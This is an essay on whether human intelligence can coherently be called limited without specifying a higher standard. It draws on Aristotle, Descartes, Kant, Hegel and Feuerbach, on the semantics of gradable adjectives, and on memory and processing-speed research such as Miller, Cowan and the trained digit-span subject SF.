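# Can human intelligence be called limited if no higher standard is given?

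## What would it mean to call human intelligence limited?

Human intelligence is the capacity of people to reason, learn, plan and solve problems. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often call it limited, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that people may never answer particular questions. Others picture a mind so far above ours that it would see us roughly as we see ants. The forum post *why do people think humans are stupid* reports encountering this comparison more than once and doubts it. In *Limits of Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (2025) expects human thought to run up against "its own intrinsic limitations", but also guesses that people have already come about nine tenths of the way to the most that any intelligence could reach.

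One objection to calling human intelligence limited is that the claim is empty until the person making it has measured, or at least conceived of, a higher or unlimited intelligence to compare with ours. This objection is called the standard argument here. The German philosophers G. W. F. Hegel and Ludwig Feuerbach both gave versions of it. Whether it works depends partly on what "intelligence" means, but much more on what "limited" means.

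### Working definitions of intelligence

Scientists have no agreed definition of intelligence. Asher (2026), in *'It's rigged'*, contrasts it with height and weight, each of which is easy to measure and express as a single number. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found them more similar than one might expect from so many. Three definitions are enough to work with here.

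One psychological definition of intelligence comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), which describes it as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted this public statement and invited 131 academics to sign it, and 52 did. Four of those who declined objected to this conception of intelligence.

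Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit machines and animals as well as people. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they surveyed other definitions and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence by learning rather than performance, as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. He did not present this as the one true definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), he compares systems with an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, so his standard is a human one.

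What counts as a limit depends on how intelligence is defined. For Legg and Hutter, a limit would be an environment in which people fail to reach their goals. For Chollet, it would be needing more practice than necessary, which raises the question of how much is necessary. Some definitions can't support the claim that human intelligence is limited. The American Psychological Association's entry in Legg and Hutter's collection, for example, starts from the fact that individuals differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt and learn. Those differences let us rank people against each other, but they don't give us a standard for judging humans as a whole.

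The philosopher Tim Crane told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that "intelligent" is a term of appraisal, like "rational" or "moral", which people apply to particular thoughts and actions in particular contexts. On this view, intelligence has no hidden nature for science to find, and no single scale ranks people, machines and animals. If Crane is right, "limited compared with what?" has no general answer, because there is no single quantity to compare.

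### Three senses of "limited"

Nobody can recite a city's telephone directory after reading it once. That is a limit on human memory, and it would still be one if no creature could do better. In this sense human intelligence is *bounded*, meaning that there are possible tasks it cannot do. Being unable to name the largest whole number is not a limit of this kind, because no such number exists.

Another way to be limited is to be *surpassed*, which means that some other actual or possible mind does better. A club chess player who loses every game to a grandmaster is limited in this way. This category is very broad, since possible minds include ones that nobody has met or built.

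McGinn's essay illustrates how someone could think that human intelligence is bounded and also that nothing could greatly surpass it. McGinn sets out an argument that no amount of clever thinking will let a person know what it is like to be a bat, because knowing an experience requires having had a similar one. For the same reason, far superior aliens might be unable to know what it is like to be human. Yet McGinn also doubts that any alien could surpass humans by more than a modest amount.

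The remaining sense of "limited" is *deficient*, which implies reproach, or at least regret. A mind is deficient if it lacks something that a mind of its kind ought to have. A ten-year-old who cannot count to five is deficient in this sense, unlike a baby who cannot do so.

The classic treatment of this idea is Aristotle's account of privation, the lack of an attribute that is in some way due. In *Metaphysics* (book V, chapter 22), he starts with a very loose sense of the word, in which even a plant is "deprived" of eyes, merely because eyes are something that a thing might have. He then distinguishes a blind man, who lacks the sight that is normal for his own nature, from a mole, which he believed was sightless by nature and so lacks sight only by contrast with its genus, the wider class of animals, which normally see. In *The Categories*, he adds that we call a creature toothless only if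 it has no teeth at the time when by nature it should have them. Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics*, he observes that a boy, a man and a eunuch are "incapable of begetting" in different senses.

The claim under discussion is about human intelligence in general. One person can fall short of the human norm, as the blind man does, but human intelligence as a whole cannot, because the norm itself is being judged. It could be deficient only in the way the mole is, by contrast with a wider class such as minds or rational beings. Anyone who says it is has to show that members of this class naturally have more intelligence than humans do. Pointing to one cleverer being would not be enough, just as the existence of eagles does not make ordinary human eyesight defective.

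Aristotle adds that people use privative words for things that have only a little of an attribute, or have it badly, as when they call a fruit "kernel-less" because its kernel is small. Similarly, people who call human intelligence limited usually mean that humans have some intelligence, but too little or less than there could be. It is then fair to ask how much would be enough.

### The standard argument

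Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To call a thing limited is to compare it with something that has more.
2. A comparison has definite content only when someone has specified the standard of comparison.
3. Nobody has specified a higher intelligence to serve as the standard for human intelligence.
4. Therefore "human intelligence is limited" has no definite content.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "no definite content" is vague, and people seem to use the argument for different purposes.

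They may mean that the claim is false, and that human intelligence is not limited because nothing is above it. The premises don't support this. A higher intelligence could exist even if nobody has specified one, just as an unmeasured mountain may still be the tallest. For the argument to show that the claim is false, premise 3 would have to be that no higher intelligence exists or could exist.

On a more careful reading, the claim that human intelligence is limited is neither true nor false until someone specifies a standard. "The station is to the left" is incomplete in the same way when the speaker has not said which way one is facing. Nothing in the argument rules out that someone will supply the missing standard.

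The claim may also be true but uninformative. If the standard is anything greater that one could imagine, then human intelligence is limited, but so is every other finite thing, including every mind cleverer than ours. A listener learns nothing about humans in particular. To make the claim informative, the speaker has to give more than a standard and say what people cannot do, or by how much they fall short.

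Premise 3 also depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If a description is enough, a sentence about a being that proves any provable theorem in a minute would seem to specify a higher standard, making the premise false. If the standard must be a mind that someone has measured, the premise is much easier to defend, but it becomes a factual claim that could later turn out to be false as new minds are measured.

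But the argument depends most on premise 1. The premise clearly holds for "surpassed", which is a comparison by definition. It also holds for "deficient", if a norm for the kind counts as the thing compared with. It looks doubtful for "bounded", because the person who cannot recite the directory fails at a task, and we can describe that failure without mentioning a second mind.

### Is "limited" like "tall" or like "bent"?

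Linguists have studied a closely related question about gradable adjectives, such as "tall", "expensive" or "wet", which describe qualities a thing can have more or less of. According to *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005), each of these adjectives places things on a scale made up of a set of degrees, an ordering of those degrees and a dimension such as height or cost. The adjectives differ in how far up the scale a thing must be for the plain adjective to be true of it.

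Whether something counts as "tall" or "expensive" depends on a comparison class, a group of similar things that the context supplies. Kennedy and McNally use the Mars Pathfinder mission as their example. The sentence "the Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false if the mission is compared with other missions to outer space, but true if it is compared with other things named Pathfinder, which include compasses and mountain bikes. Someone who calls the mission expensive with no comparison class in mind has not said anything definite. According to the standard argument, the same is true of someone who calls human intelligence "limited" without a higher standard.

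"Bent", by contrast, applies to a rod with any bend at all, however bent other rods are. "Open", "wet" and "awake" work the same way. These words are still gradable, since one rod can be more bent than another, but their standard is fixed at the bottom of the scale. For "straight" and "full", it is fixed at the top.

Kennedy and McNally give several tests for telling the two groups apart, which can also be applied to "limited". Denying a word like "open" denies even the smallest degree of it, so "the door isn't open, but it is ajar" is a contradiction. So is "the offer isn't limited, but it ends on Friday". "Tall" is different, because a boy may be not tall and yet of normal height for his age. Comparatives give the same result. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, then the floor is wet, whereas a rod can be longer than another rod and still be short. If one train ticket is more limited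 than another, it must have some restriction. Finally, "completely straight" is good English and "completely bent" is odd. Similarly, "completely unlimited" seems natural and "completely limited" seems odd.

So far "limited" looks like "bent", and premise 1 looks false, but some evidence points the other way. Kennedy and McNally find that "very" goes well with adjectives like "expensive" and badly with ones like "open" ("I always leave the door very open"). It goes well with "limited". The phrase "a man of limited means" also compares a man's money with what other people have, which is why nobody uses it to describe a millionaire, even though a millionaire's money would run out too. "A person of limited intelligence" makes a similar comparison.

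Perhaps "limited" can be used both like "bent" and like "tall". Kennedy and McNally show that "dry" has both uses. A region can be neither dry nor wet compared with other regions, but a glass that is not dry is wet. Calling human intelligence limited means that it is bounded if the word is used like "bent", and that others surpass it or that it falls below a norm if the word is used like "tall".

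Defenders of the standard argument can also reply to the "bent" use. They can say that "bent" depends on "straight", and that everyone knows what a straight rod would be, but hardly anyone could say what an unlimited intelligence would be. Their opponents will answer that we can see a bend by looking at the rod itself, without first finding a straight one, and that we can see a failed task in the same way. This disagreement is substantive, and the grammar of the word "limited" will not settle it.

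### Kinds of scale

If intelligence forms a scale at all, it matters whether that scale has a highest point. Kennedy and McNally classify scales by whether they have a lowest degree, a highest degree, both or neither. Here, a *closed scale* means one with a highest point, and an *open scale* means one without. Places in a race form a closed scale, because nobody can finish ahead of first. The Celsius scale is open in this sense, because it includes no highest number of degrees.

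Ordinary usage treats intelligence as an open scale, one that lacks a minimum, a maximum or both. People say that a glass is half full but not that a student is half intelligent, and "half" makes sense only on a scale with two ends. This is weak evidence about intelligence itself, because tests of this kind also imply that "expensive" has no lowest degree, even though a thing can cost nothing.

The other distinction, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, concerns how much the numbers on a scale mean. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) called a scale *ordinal* if it gives only an order. Race positions are ordinal because they are still first, second and third even if the winner beat the runner-up by a second and the runner-up beat the third runner by ten minutes. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is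 as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. An interval scale does not support claims such as "twice as much", because its zero point is only a convention. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Ratios require a true zero, such as weight and length have.

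Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal. In his view, they are meant to approximate interval scales, and psychologists do not need to define zero intelligence. IQ scores fit this description fairly well. Asher explains that testers set the average at 100, with about two thirds of people scoring between 85 and 115. A score is therefore essentially a person's position relative to other people. If everyone became much cleverer overnight, a newly standardised test would still give an average of 100.

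Stevens's scheme dominated statistical practice in the social sciences for almost fifty years, but Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that those who rely on it had never dealt with the early criticisms. Even so, the scheme is useful for checking claims about intelligence. The claim that another mind surpasses ours requires only an ordinal scale. McGinn discusses a *Star Trek* episode in which an alien species stands to humans as humans stand to the amoeba, and asks whether it makes sense to call the aliens a billion times more intelligent than we are. It does not make sense on an ordinal or an interval scale. McGinn's own estimate that we are nine tenths of the way to the limit has a similar problem, since it needs a scale with two ends and even spacing between them.

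The standard for calling intelligence limited also depends on whether the scale of intelligence has a highest point. If the scale is closed, its highest point can serve as the standard, and "limited" can mean "below the top" even if no mind has ever been there. If the scale is open, and each point on it corresponds to a possible mind, then some possible mind surpasses every mind that exists. Human intelligence would then be limited, but so would any other intelligence.

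## Does knowing a limit require knowing something beyond it?

People who use the standard argument ask for a higher intelligence to compare ours with. Several philosophers have made a related claim, that nobody can recognise a limit without some grasp of what lies past it. The standard argument concerns what it means to call a mind limited, while these philosophers mostly asked how a mind could find out that it is. But if they were right, the demand for a higher standard would have some support. They disagreed about how much has to lie past the limit, and some of their answers support the standard argument much more than others.

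### Descartes on recognising one's own defects

The best-known version comes from René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Its narrator, whom commentators call the meditator, tries to doubt everything he can. By the third meditation, he is certain of little more than that he exists and thinks. He then searches his ideas for one he could not have produced himself, and settles on the idea of God, an infinite being.

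Descartes's proof that God exists relies on ranking things by how much reality they have, with more independent things having more. The shape of a piece of wax cannot exist without the wax. A finite substance depends only on God, and God depends on nothing. Descartes ranks ideas by what they represent, so the idea of an infinite being has more "representative reality" than the idea of a stone. He adds the principle that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. He concludes that only an infinite being could have caused the idea of an infinite being.

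One might object that the meditator formed the idea of the infinite by negating the finite, just as we form the idea of darkness by negating light. Descartes replies that whenever he doubts or wants something, he understands that he lacks something and is not wholly perfect. He argues that he could not understand this without an idea of a more perfect being, which enables him to recognize his "own defects by comparison".

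Anat Schechtman (2014), in *Descartes's Argument for the Existence of the Idea of an Infinite Being*, reads this passage as an argument in five steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. I understand that I am finite, because I doubt.
2. I could not understand this unless I had an idea of an infinite being, on which my idea of a finite being depends.
3. So I have an idea of an infinite being, and my idea of a finite being depends on it.
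4. Given this dependence, my idea of the infinite does not come from ideas of finite things. Nor is it merely the idea of something whose limits I cannot find.
5. So my idea has infinite representative reality, as the proof requires.

Almost all of the argument depends on step 2. Schechtman connects it with a letter of 1649, in which Descartes explains that when he thinks of being in general, without asking whether it is finite or infinite, he thinks of infinite being. To think of a finite being, he has to take something away. The idea of the infinite therefore comes before the idea of the finite.

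The letter restates step 2 without giving a reason to believe it. On Schechtman's reading, Descartes has no further argument. The meditator compares his two ideas and clearly sees that one depends on the other. Schechtman grants that some of Descartes's critics would not see this and does not try to prove it from premises they would accept, so a reader who shares their doubts is given no reason to drop them.

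Descartes's sentence also mentions a more perfect being, but his proof needs an infinite one. Schechtman argues from the context that he meant a being incomparably greater than any limited thing. Schechtman is probably right about what he meant, but doubt seems to require a much lower standard of comparison. A woman who cannot remember a name knows that she lacks it. She is comparing herself with someone who remembers it, perhaps herself yesterday, and doesn't need to think of a being who knows everything.

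Even for Descartes, we compare ourselves with an idea. He infers God's existence later, using the principle about causes. Someone who rejects that principle can accept everything he says about recognising defects and still deny that any higher mind exists.

### Building the higher idea from below

Descartes published the *Meditations* with his replies to objections from other philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, Hobbes argues that to call God infinite is only to say that I cannot imagine any outermost parts of God without imagining further parts beyond them. The word therefore gives me an idea of my own limits, not of God's infinity. This reverses Descartes's order, because Hobbes thinks we run into our limits first and then use "infinite" to name whatever lies past them.

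The other critic, Pierre Gassendi, argues in *Objections V and Replies* that the perfections people attribute to God all come from things they admire in themselves, such as long life, power and knowledge. He says people enlarge these as much as they can and call the results eternity, omnipotence and omniscience. He compares this to how some ancient philosophers started from the one world they could see and arrived at the idea of infinitely many worlds. Nobody thinks that infinitely many worlds must have caused that idea.

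Descartes replied by asking how we could enlarge these perfections if we did not already have an idea of something greater. This is not convincing. A child who has learned the rule of adding one can go past any number she has reached without first having the idea of an infinite number. In the same way, someone who knows the difference between remembering ten names and twenty can think of a mind that remembers a million.

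Descartes conceded much of this to Hobbes, who had asked what idea he could have of God's understanding. Descartes answered that everyone perceives that he understands some things, and can form the idea of God's understanding by extending this indefinitely. This is Gassendi's method applied to intelligence. Descartes could still say that we can extend our ideas indefinitely only because we already have the idea of the infinite, but that would return him to step 2.

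Descartes has a better defence in his distinction between the infinite and the indefinite. However many stars we imagine, God could have created more, so Descartes calls their number indefinite because we find no limit to it. In God's case, he says, we positively understand that there is no limit. Repeatedly enlarging a finite thing gives us only the indefinite, and Schechtman uses this point against commentators who think the meditator reaches the infinite by enlarging his own perfections. The distinction might save the proof of God's existence, but it makes no difference to claims about human intelligence, because a mind indefinitely greater than ours, or only slightly greater, would also surpass us.

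Gassendi also questioned the step from lacking something to having an idea of a better being. The bread a hungry man wants is more perfect than the emptiness of his stomach, but not more perfect than the man. Descartes replied that the man is in a more perfect state when he does not need bread than when he does. This seems right, but then we are comparing the man with himself after a meal, not with a higher being. If hunger works like this, doubt should too, since I can compare my present state with the one I would be in if I knew the answer.

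Gassendi and Descartes also disagreed about how much an idea has to contain. Gassendi wrote that a man who has never left an underground cave would make a fool of himself if he took his idea of the cave for an idea of the whole world, and that our idea of the infinite is even less adequate. Descartes answered that a beginner who understands that a triangle is a figure bounded by three lines has an idea of the whole triangle, even though geometers know many properties of it that she does not. Descartes is right if all we want is something to compare ourselves with, since we can say what a mind would have to do to beat human memory without knowing how it would do it. But Gassendi's objection still applies if we ask how far below such a mind we are, because we can't tell that from our idea of it, just as the beginner can't tell from her definition how much geometry she has yet to learn.

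### Kant's merely conceivable understanding

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant needed the idea of another kind of understanding to explain why living things seem designed. He thought that people cannot make sense of even a blade of grass except as something that an intelligent cause intended. He wanted to explain this by a peculiarity of human understanding and to leave open whether anyone had in fact designed the grass. In section 77, he points out that this kind of explanation presupposes the idea of a possible understanding different from ours.

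Kant says human understanding is "discursive", meaning that it works with general concepts and relies on experience for the details. We can't work out from the concept of a dog how many spots a particular dog has, so we have to look. We also explain a whole from its parts. An "intuitive" understanding would go from the whole to the parts, and would not see the way the parts fit together as a matter of chance. Kant calls such a mind an *intellectus archetypus*, or archetypal intellect. He admits that he conceives of it negatively, as an understanding that is not discursive.

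Kant says we have to prove only that the contrast with our own understanding leads us to the idea of an archetypal intellect, and that this idea contains no contradiction. We do not have to prove that such an intellect is possible. This is a weak requirement, because Kant did not think that freedom from contradiction shows that a thing could really exist. No one has measured an archetypal intellect, and Kant does not argue, as Descartes did of God, that it must exist because we have an idea of it.

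"Peculiar" is a comparative word, so it calls for a contrast, but Kant's point goes beyond the meaning of the word. When people fail at something, the reason may lie in them or in the task. For some two thousand years, geometers tried and failed to divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such construction exists, so a cleverer geometer would have failed too, though it would have been natural to blame the earlier failures on a lack of cleverness. To blame a failure on our own understanding, we have to suppose that someone or something else could have succeeded, and for that we need at least a consistent idea of success.

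The same example shows that consistency can be hard to establish. A geometer in 1700 could have described a superior being who trisects any angle with ruler and compass, and nobody could have pointed out the contradiction. More ambitious ideas carry a greater risk of hidden contradiction. The idea of a mind that remembers twice as many names as any person is almost certainly consistent, but it is much less clear whether the idea of a mind with no limits at all is consistent.

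Conceiving of a different understanding also doesn't show that we really have the limit. Kant thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had ordered. He extended this to any finite reason similar to ours in quality, however far it surpassed ours in degree. Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection 69 years later, and most biologists would say that it did much of what Kant had ruled out. The archetypal intellect is still just as conceivable, but Kant seems to have drawn the limit in the wrong place.

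### Hegel and Wittgenstein on getting past the limit

In discussing Kant's philosophy, Hegel claims that nobody knows, or even feels, that something is a limit or defect without already being beyond it. He thinks Kant overlooked this when he set a limit to human knowledge. A stone has limits but is not aware of them. An animal can feel pain, which Hegel takes to mean that its life as a whole extends beyond its particular state, so that it experiences the conflict between the two. Similarly, he thinks we call our knowledge limited only when we compare it with an idea of complete knowledge, which must already be present in our minds. Hegel concludes that a philosopher who declares a limit to human knowledge is already beyond it.

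James Kreines (2007), in *Between the Bounds of Experience and Divine Intuition*, attributes a more detailed strategy to Hegel. Kant held that we can know things only within the bounds of experience, and that we cannot know objects that only a divine intuition could reach. According to Kreines, Hegel wants to separate these claims by showing that we can know more about natural kinds and laws than Kant's bounds allow, without divine intuition. If this works, we have no legitimate need even to conceive of a divine intuition, or to conclude that our own knowledge is restricted by comparison. This comes close to the standard argument, because Hegel's removal of the higher standard also removes the claim that we fall short of it.

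Thinking may also depend on some of its bounds. In *Kant, Hegel, and the bounds of thought*, Katerina Deligiorgi (2002) finds that both philosophers treat bounds as conditions that make rational thinking possible. The rules of chess confine a bishop to the diagonals, but someone who ignored them would not be playing better chess. If some bounds on human thought are like this, a mind without them would not be a higher standard for ours.

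Hegel claimed that to know a limit is already to be beyond it. Whether this is true depends on what "beyond" means. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that human eyes miss. Someone who knows this has gone beyond human vision in thought, but still cannot see the patterns. A mathematician can prove that a very long number is not prime, and therefore has factors other than 1 and itself, without being able to find any of them. In both cases, people can think about what lies past the limit without gaining the ability they lack. Hegel's conclusion follows only when the supposed limit is on what we can think about at all.

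In the preface to his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that to draw a limit to thought, we would have to be able to think both sides of it, and so to think what cannot be thought. He concludes that we can draw the limit only in language, and that whatever lies on the other side is nonsense. This is persuasive about limits on thought, because having the thought is the very ability that is supposed to be missing. But it does not apply to limits on memory, speed or skill at solving problems, since we can think about better performance in each of them. It also leaves open whether there are theories that people could refer to but never understand, as those who believe in cognitive closure suppose.

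### Feuerbach on the limits of a species

In the *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza defined a thing as finite in its kind if another thing of the same kind can limit it. A body is finite because we can always conceive of a larger one. One thought can limit another, but a body cannot limit a thought. Applied to intelligence, this definition fits "limited" in the sense of surpassed, but not in the sense of bounded. The best possible player of noughts and crosses might be able to do nothing else, but it would not be finite as a player of that game, because no player could be better.

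Feuerbach went further in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), arguing that no being is limited in its own eyes and that its limits exist only from the point of view of some higher being. A mayfly's life is very short compared with the lives of other animals, but he thinks it feels as long to the mayfly as a life of many years does to them. To a caterpillar, he says, a leaf is an infinite space. If plants could see and judge, each would think its own blossom the most beautiful, because its taste would reach exactly as far as its power to produce blossoms. Likewise, he says, a being with a limited understanding is perfectly satisfied with it and does not experience it as a limitation.

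Feuerbach makes an exception for individual people, who can recognize their own limits by comparing themselves with the human species, which he regards as perfect and infinite. He thinks people call human reason itself limited to avoid shame. People are ashamed of a limit that is theirs alone, but they need not worry about failing to understand something if they can convince themselves that nobody could understand it. All this supports his main thesis, that the infinite being religious people worship is really human nature.

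Feuerbach may be right about some people's motives, but this has no bearing on whether human reason is limited. A student who fails an exam may claim out of vanity that nobody could have passed it, and the claim may still be true.

Feuerbach's larger mistake is to infer what a being is like from what it can notice. A mayfly dies very soon, whether or not its life seems short to it. He could reply that he means only that the shortness of its life is not a limit *for the mayfly*. But then he is describing how content it is, and a species can be content and still be limited.

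It is also doubtful that a being can judge only what it can produce. Feuerbach himself says that a man who writes a bad poem and knows it is bad is less limited than one who writes a bad poem and thinks it good, but he treats this conflict between judging and producing as a merely individual matter. Yet some tasks are beyond every human being even though almost anyone could judge the result. For example, nobody can recite the telephone directory after one reading, but anyone holding the directory could check an attempt. The whole species fails by a standard that its own members can apply, so recognizing this limit doesn't require a perspective outside the species.

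### Having a limit and knowing about it

Human senses could not detect radio waves in 1500. Nobody could have said so then, because nobody had thought of radio waves, or of a creature or instrument that could detect them. In general, whether a mind is bounded or surpassed does not depend on anyone having thought of a mind that can do more.

Descartes's and Hegel's remarks about recognising limits therefore do not support the view that human intelligence has no limits until someone specifies a higher one. Defenders of the standard argument could instead claim that nobody can *know* that human intelligence is limited. But this is a much weaker claim than their original one, which was that calling human intelligence limited has no content. A statement can have definite content even when nobody knows whether it is true, as "The number of stars is even" does.

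We can understand "this rope is too short to reach the ground" without having any concept of an infinitely long rope. We only need the idea of a rope a little longer than this one. This is an objection to one way someone might defend Descartes's step 2, which is to read it as the claim that nobody can understand the word "limited" without the concept of something unlimited.

### How much has to lie beyond the limit?

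The rope also suggests that people can know they have a limit without an actual higher mind to compare themselves with. A person who has forgotten a name can recognise the lapse without meeting anyone cleverer. People do not always need the idea of a higher mind either. To know that I cannot recite the directory, I have to understand what reciting it would be, but I do not have to imagine anyone who could do it.

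To know that I am limited, I need some thought of *more than this*, because nobody can know that she is unable to do a particular thing if she cannot think of it. This part of the classical argument holds, but it is close to a truism. The requirement is also very easy to meet, because the thought can leave out how the thing would be done and who would do it. Anyone who asks a question she cannot answer has already had such a thought. This adds very little to the standard argument, because most people who call human intelligence limited can name at least one thing they would like to know or do and can't.

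Some claims about limits do require more. To say that a failure is due to us and not to the task, we need Kant's consistent idea of someone or something succeeding. To say that minds far above ours are possible, we need more than a consistent idea. We can imagine without contradiction a spacecraft that travels faster than light, but according to our best physics nobody could build one. Similarly, we can form a definite idea of a greater mind by enlarging human intelligence in imagination, as Gassendi describes, without knowing whether such a mind could exist.

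Calling our limits "defects", as Descartes does, also requires a norm, for the reason Aristotle gave. Descartes remarks in his replies to Hobbes that sticks and stones cannot see, but we do not call them blind. His Latin word *perfectus* can also mean "complete", and if he means only that a person who doubts is incomplete, few would disagree. Gassendi found it hardly surprising that the meditator lacks some things, since he is not everything. To show that doubt is a defect, Descartes would need a reason to think humans ought to be free of it, and comparing them with a more perfect being does not provide one.

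## Can a limit be shown without a higher mind to compare with?

One reply to the standard argument is that we can use tasks, rather than a higher mind, to show that people are bounded. We describe a task, state what counts as success and under what conditions, and find that nobody succeeds. If this works, "bounded" is an exception to the argument's premise 1, that every limit is a comparison.

Psychologists have long measured memory in this way. Their results mostly support the reply, though it is hard to say exactly what the limit is.

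### How much can people hold in mind?

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, by the psychologist George Miller (1956), reviewed experiments in which listeners heard tones of different pitches and tried to identify each one by number. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller expressed the result in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives and each doubling of the alternatives adds another. However many tones the experimenters used, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to identify about six tones without error. The figure was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water.

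These experiments do not need a better listener as a judge, because the experimenter knows which tone was played. The experimenter finds the limit by adding tones until the listener's performance levels off. Miller mentions that people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, and says he cannot explain it. They surpass ordinary listeners, but the limit of 2.5 bits would describe ordinary listeners just as well if nobody had absolute pitch.

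Miller also reviewed tests of immediate memory, in which people heard a list and repeated it. He concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of *chunks*, or familiar units, however much information each contains. He had expected it to hold a fixed number of bits. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits and a random English word about 10, so someone who could repeat seven digits should have managed only two or three words, but people managed about five. His colleague Sidney Smith learned to rename groups of binary digits as single digits (101 became 5, for example), and eventually repeated about 40 binary digits, where most people manage nine. Miller suspected it was a coincidence that the number seven turned up in both kinds of experiment.

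In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that seven is too high an estimate of how many chunks short-term memory can hold. People group items as they listen, so counting the items they repeat overstates the number of chunks they remember. Someone who notices that the letters *fbicbsibmirs* spell out FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can recall all twelve, but has only four things to remember. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that make grouping difficult, for example by showing too many items at once or by having people repeat a single word aloud during the test. People in these experiments remembered about four chunks on average.

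*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival to the theory that memory has a fixed number of places. On the rival theory, people can hold any number of items but divide a limited resource among them, so each extra item makes the others less precise. The theories differ on what kind of limit people have, but on either one, people cannot hold twenty unrelated items precisely.

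### A limit that moved

Other experiments make a limit harder to show. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, reported that a student raised his memory span from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Faloon himself, identified in the reports as SF. Ericsson later described him in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, published in Nautilus, as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

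An experimenter read SF random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that on the fourth day SF explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to code groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. A group like 896 can't be a time, so he coded it as the age of a very old man, 89.6. He also learned to organise these codes in long-term memory, and by the end he could recall over 90 per cent of the digits from an hour's session. But his span for random consonants was still about seven.

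*Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports that two other adults with average spans also learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits, although for one of them the researchers chose digits that fitted historical dates he knew. Memory athletes have since repeated lists of several hundred digits at the same pace.

So the fact that nobody has done something is weaker evidence that nobody can do it than it looks, especially when nobody has tried very hard. A psychologist in 1975 could have tested thousands of people, found that none could repeat 80 digits, and concluded that the human mind was incapable of it, when the tests showed only that people can't do it without training. SF's own opinion on the fourth day was no more reliable.

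The trained subjects do not show that memory is unlimited, though. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* concludes in its abstract that there is "seemingly no limit" to memory performance with practice. Taken literally, that is false. A person who listened to one digit per second for 80 years without sleeping would hear about 2.5 billion digits, so nobody will ever repeat a list of three billion. That limit comes from the human lifespan and has little to do with intelligence, but it shows that a limit exists. If Cowan is right, the number of chunks the trained subjects could hold did not change, and they only learned to fit more into each one and to keep the results in long-term memory.

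### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) looked for a limit on speed instead of storage. They surveyed nearly a century of measurements and estimated that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

Such a rate is calculated by counting only the differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains 226 bits, and the 2018 record holder memorised it in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. In another event, a competitor memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

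The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from 4.9 bits per second to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The figure also depends on what we count. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if we count sounds, but about 13 if we count words. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They think this control carries most of the information a person handles. Xie and Alanwar accept the estimate for language, reading and deliberate choice, the activities people usually have in mind when they discuss intelligence.

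Zheng and Meister call this rate slow, and "slow" is a comparative word like "tall". They compare it with the light-sensitive cone cells in one human eye, which can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so they are comparing a person with a part of the same person, not with a faster mind. They also mention home internet connections. "About 10 bits per second" has a definite meaning even without a comparison.

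### Tasks beyond anyone's reach

A defender of the standard argument could say that human performance is still the standard in most of these experiments. We know that seven digits is a modest number because other people have repeated 80. To answer this objection, we need a standard that we can specify before anyone has met it.

In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and challenged its readers to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. A patient person could check an answer with pencil and paper in a day or two, since it takes about 4,000 multiplications of single digits. But a computer looking for the answer by trying possible divisors one after another, at a billion per second, would have needed vastly longer than the age of the universe. A team of volunteers with better methods and about 1,600 computers found the factors in 1994.

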